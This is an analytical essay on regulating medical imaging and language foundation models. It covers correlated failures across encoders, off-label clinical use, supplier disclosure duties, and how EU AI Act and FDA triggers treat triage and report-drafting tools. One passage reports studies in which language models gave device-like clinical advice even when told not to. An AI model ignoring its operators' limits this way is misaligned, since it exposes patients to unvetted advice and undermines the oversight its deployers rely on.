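Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, tested 11 public image encoders on five tasks that involve outlining something in a medical image, such as a polyp or a brain tumour. They kept each encoder frozen and trained four small heads on it from different random starting points. They scored each head's outline on every test image and checked whether the heads did badly on the same images.

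Scores from heads on the same encoder, or on two closely related versions of one, had an average correlation of 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task. For heads on different encoders, the range was 0.23 to 0.68. This is good evidence that an encoder's weaknesses pass to whatever developers build on it. The result probably overstates the effect for real products, because all the heads for a task learned from the same images, whereas two companies would use their own data. It also doesn't cover products that do different jobs, such as a triage alert and a nodule marker.

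Different encoders also shared many failures. Choi and colleagues express this as an effective number of models:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

On polyp images, four different encoders were worth only about 1.56 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.52 between their failures.

Suppose a hospital buys two triage tools, each of which misses 50 of every 1,000 collapsed lungs. If their misses were independent, both would miss two or three of the 1,000. At a correlation of 0.52, both would miss about 27. Buying the second tool from a company with a different base model would help much less than the hospital might expect.

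Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. When the team retrained whole encoders to outline the optic cup, part of the nerve at the back of the eye, the correlation between models that started from the same encoder stayed at about 0.87. Between models that started from different encoders, it rose from 0.31 to about 0.6, probably because they had all learned from the same images. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model therefore shouldn't assume that this removes the model's inherited faults.

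Some evidence points the other way. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared several public models by having each pick the ten chest X-rays it treated as most similar to a given X-ray. On average, two models agreed on fewer than one of the ten. Medical base models evidently still describe images quite differently, though two such models can fail on the same blurred X-ray. The study also found that the image encoder in LLaVA-Med has the same weights as one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, so two products can share a component even if their base models have different names.

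Whether models agree too much depends on what they are compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that researchers have to choose what "independent" models would look like, and some images are hard for every model. Choi and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each image was for other encoders. The gap in agreement between heads that shared an encoder and heads that didn't widened, so difficult images don't explain the gap.

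Models from different developers share some faults. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six differently built VLMs on 856 chest X-rays. The models tended to report common findings that weren't there, miss rare ones, and make their most serious fabrications on normal X-rays. Among language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were correlated across companies, and more strongly within one company. A file on a single base model would help a regulator trace faults specific to that model, but to find faults that many models share, the regulator would need to run the same test on all the products.

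### Do users keep to the label?

Clinicians don't always use software as labeled, even when its purpose is narrow. In April 2022 the FDA issued *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, a letter about triage software that flags scans with a possible blocked artery in the brain. It updated the letter in July 2023, after a study it had funded suggested that providers might not know what the software was for. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices*, the FDA stressed that the software gives no diagnostic information.

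*How AI should be used in radiology* found incomplete or ambiguous statements of intended use for many commercial products. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* cites a review in which only 4 of 213 regulated radiology products were clearly labelled for use in children. It also reports a 2022 warning from American radiologists that triage tools trained on adults had moved important findings in children down the queue. A rule on general-purpose models would not have prevented either the unclear labelling or the triage errors, because the tools were narrow.

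General models make off-label use easier. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) imagine a chat tool that helps general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. One doctor asks it to check an X-ray for cancer. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers, so in practice its purpose now covers other lung diseases for which the maker has no evidence. Onitiu and colleagues want makers to start from the tasks users could foreseeably give the model and work back to the intended use and its risks.

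Smith and Price (2025), in *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, reply that doctors have long used drugs and devices outside their approved purposes. They accept that chat blurs the line between what software can do and what it is for, but they think that trying to foresee every use could make regulation "unworkable". Much of the oversight would have to come from health systems, which can see how staff use the software. Their argument is persuasive for a hospital with a strong informatics team, but a small practice can't do that monitoring.

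Written instructions to a model are weak protection. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, found that two popular language models readily gave clinical advice of a kind that would make them medical devices if their makers sold them for that purpose. According to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions*, the models did so even when told not to, most often in simulated emergencies. Doctors also use such tools without authorisation. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed physicians' free-text descriptions of what they use the tools for, which can't show how common the practice is.

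In February 2026 the MHRA, Britain's device regulator, discussed the problem with companies, clinicians and researchers, and published their views, which are not its policy, in *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. Participants wanted regulators to judge software by the risk of its outputs instead of its inner workings, and to require technical limits because disclaimers aren't enough. But they also warned that if regulated products refuse questions, users may turn to general chatbots that answer them. They therefore recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, which amounts to a rule on general models whatever their makers claim.

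A claim works as a limit when the maker builds it into the software, but it works badly when a company uses it to avoid responsibility. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* describes how makers of general assistants stay outside device rules by disclaiming medical advice in their terms of service. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses from their policies to reduce their exposure to the AI Act.

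### Can a device maker test what it cannot inspect?

A maker can often find a fault without knowing its cause. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested five open models, including MedGemma and Lingshu, on 6,048 questions about chest X-rays. It found that a model can have competitive overall accuracy yet never detect one of the diagnoses, and can give fluent explanations for its wrong answers.

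A model's average accuracy can hide its failure on a single finding. Suppose a test covers 14 findings equally, the correct answer is "yes" for half the questions on each, and a model gets 85 per cent right on 13 of the findings. If it always answers "no" for the last finding, its accuracy there is 50 per cent, but its overall accuracy is still 82.5 per cent. Anyone who can run the model can detect this failure by breaking down the results by finding. The maker of a seven-finding triage tool can therefore do most of its testing without the supplier's help. The maker of a drafting tool that covers 100 findings needs far more cases and would benefit more from knowing which findings to check most closely.

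Some facts are easy for the supplier to disclose but hard for anyone else to discover, such as whether the training data included children. A maker that doesn't ask may never test for poor performance in children. According to the paediatric review, only 28 of 149 AI devices labelled for children in 2024 had used children's data in validation.

More testing on the same images won't reveal whether they were also in the foundation model's training data. Many device makers test on public X-ray collections, which model suppliers can also easily use for training. Even Choi and colleagues left open whether their test images overlapped with the encoders' training data. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) notes that developers usually don't disclose what they trained a foundation model on. A maker can avoid the problem by collecting new scans after the model's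 release, but this costs more than asking the supplier, and the maker has to repeat it for each new version.

### Do rules on model type cover the risky systems?

Based on the Virchow2 estimate, the AI Act's compute thresholds probably leave out pathology encoders that many cancer tests could share. A rule limited to generative models would similarly miss an image classifier that decides which mammograms no radiologist will read, yet it would cover UpDoc's insulin app, in which a fixed algorithm applies the doctor's dosing rules.

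Some countries have nevertheless written model type into device review. In 2025, South Korea published guidelines for approving generative AI devices, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, and *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* says China's review process depends on the type of algorithm. Such guidance makes sense for choosing tests, since only software that writes text can invent a finding in a sentence. It is less useful for deciding how dangerous a product is. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* finds that existing device rules suit narrow tools, including some generative ones, but have more trouble with adaptable models that serve many purposes. Breadth of use seems to strain the categories more than generative technology does.

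Rules could also depend on a model's impact or on the company that develops it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes thresholds based on impact, such as the number of a model's commercial users. A medical version could count the authorised devices that use a base model, and so cover a popular slide encoder however little compute went into it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, because their products change too quickly for rules on models or uses. The proposal is about the most capable models and doesn't consider narrow systems, so it could help with general chatbots but would probably not cover a small company that sells an imaging encoder.

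### Three products under each trigger

The following comparison uses three products. A triage tool uses an image-only encoder to flag seven conditions on CT scans. A company's drafting tool, built on an open vision-language model, writes chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. A hospital has fine-tuned the same model to draft these reports for its own radiologists. The triage tool carries the lowest clinical risk, because a missed case stays in the queue. The two drafting tools carry about the same risk, although perhaps nobody outside the hospital has tested its version.

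| Trigger | Triage tool | Company's drafter | Hospital's drafter | Result changes, risk doesn't | Risk changes, result doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device types (in force) | Triage type, 510(k) | No type yet, probably De Novo | Unclear | Company's and hospital's drafters | None |
| EU device class (in force) | Probably IIb, with a notified body | Probably IIb, with a notified body | In-house exemption, no notified body | Company's and hospital's drafters | Triage tool and company's drafter |
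| AI Act high-risk duties (from August 2028) | Yes | Yes | No | Company's and hospital's drafters | Triage tool and company's drafter |
| AI Act model rules (in force) | Probably none | On the VLM's developer | On the VLM's developer | Triage tool, if it switches to the VLM but sends the same alerts | Either drafter, if radiologists stop reviewing drafts |
| FDA risk grid (proposed) | Lower | Higher | Higher, if the FDA reviewed it | None | Either drafter, if radiologists review drafts carelessly |
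| FDA foundation-model tag (planned) | Yes, if the encoder counts | Yes | No, because it isn't on the FDA's list | Company's and hospital's drafters | Triage tool and company's drafter |
| Mosaic's petition (proposed) | No change | No change | Covers a VLM sold for reading images, but not a free general one | Hospital's drafter, with a bought or a free VLM | None |

The most common mismatch is between the two drafting tools. They use the same base model and do the same job, but the law treats them differently because a company sells one and a hospital made the other. That difference has little to do with whether rules attach to the model or to its use. Some reasons favor looser rules for the hospital, which can test the software on its own patients and exposes fewer people to any fault. Those reasons are weaker for a large health system such as Northwestern Medicine.

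The proposed FDA grid follows clinical risk most closely, and the AI Act's model rules, which have a different aim, follow it least closely. If the European hospital stopped reviewing drafts that its model labeled normal, the risk to patients would rise sharply. But the VLM developer's duties would not change, and the tool would stay outside the high-risk category as long as the hospital met the conditions for in-house devices.

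### Mixed designs

The two approaches can work together if the device maker is responsible for the product and the model supplier must disclose what it knows about the model. The EU's AI Act, which came out of a compromise, already partly combines them. According to Aspen Digital, Parliament wanted public disclosures for all foundation models, the Council preferred a code of conduct, and the Commission proposed heavier duties for models with high-impact capabilities.

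*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to put duties on both the company that develops a general model and the company that adapts it to a particular use. It models a game in which the two share the revenue. A weak safety standard that binds only the adapter can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, for example because the developer spends less on safety when it expects the adapter to make up the difference. Suitable standards on both companies can produce a better result. The paper has no data on real companies, but a supplier with few medical customers could plausibly behave like the developer in the game.

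Wang and colleagues favour rules on use but don't want to exempt suppliers. A few companies control the core models, and product makers increasingly depend on them. Dividing the blame for an error is difficult, though. American product liability law generally holds a component's supplier responsible only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the product. Once a hospital has fine-tuned a VLM, the supplier's part is hard to separate from the hospital's. A disclosure duty avoids much of this problem, because a regulator doesn't need to work out who caused a particular error to check whether the supplier handed over the required information.

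The remaining question is when the supplier's duty should begin. Under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, it applies only when the model is used in a high-risk product, which leaves out the hospital's drafter. The article also exempts slide encoders that are free and open source. For open models, the information would have to come with the download, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the summaries developers publish today are inadequate.

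The disclosures could be short. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* argues that the use should decide which risks matter, so a supplier of imaging models wouldn't need to answer questions about hiring or credit. The evidence above suggests disclosing the ages of the patients in the training data, the types of scanner, the public test sets the developer trained on, any components taken from other models, and known faults. The triage company could use the patients' ages to decide whether to test on children, and the drafting company could use the list of public test sets to choose test images the model wasn't trained on.

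Information about faults also has to travel from the products back to the base model's developer. If radiologists find that the drafting tool keeps missing small air leaks, the company can report the problem to the authorities, but the fault may be in the VLM. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, although developers of the most capable models must report such incidents too. Most medical base models fall below that tier. Unless the law or a contract requires someone to pass on the report, the hospital that fine-tuned the same VLM may never hear about the problem.
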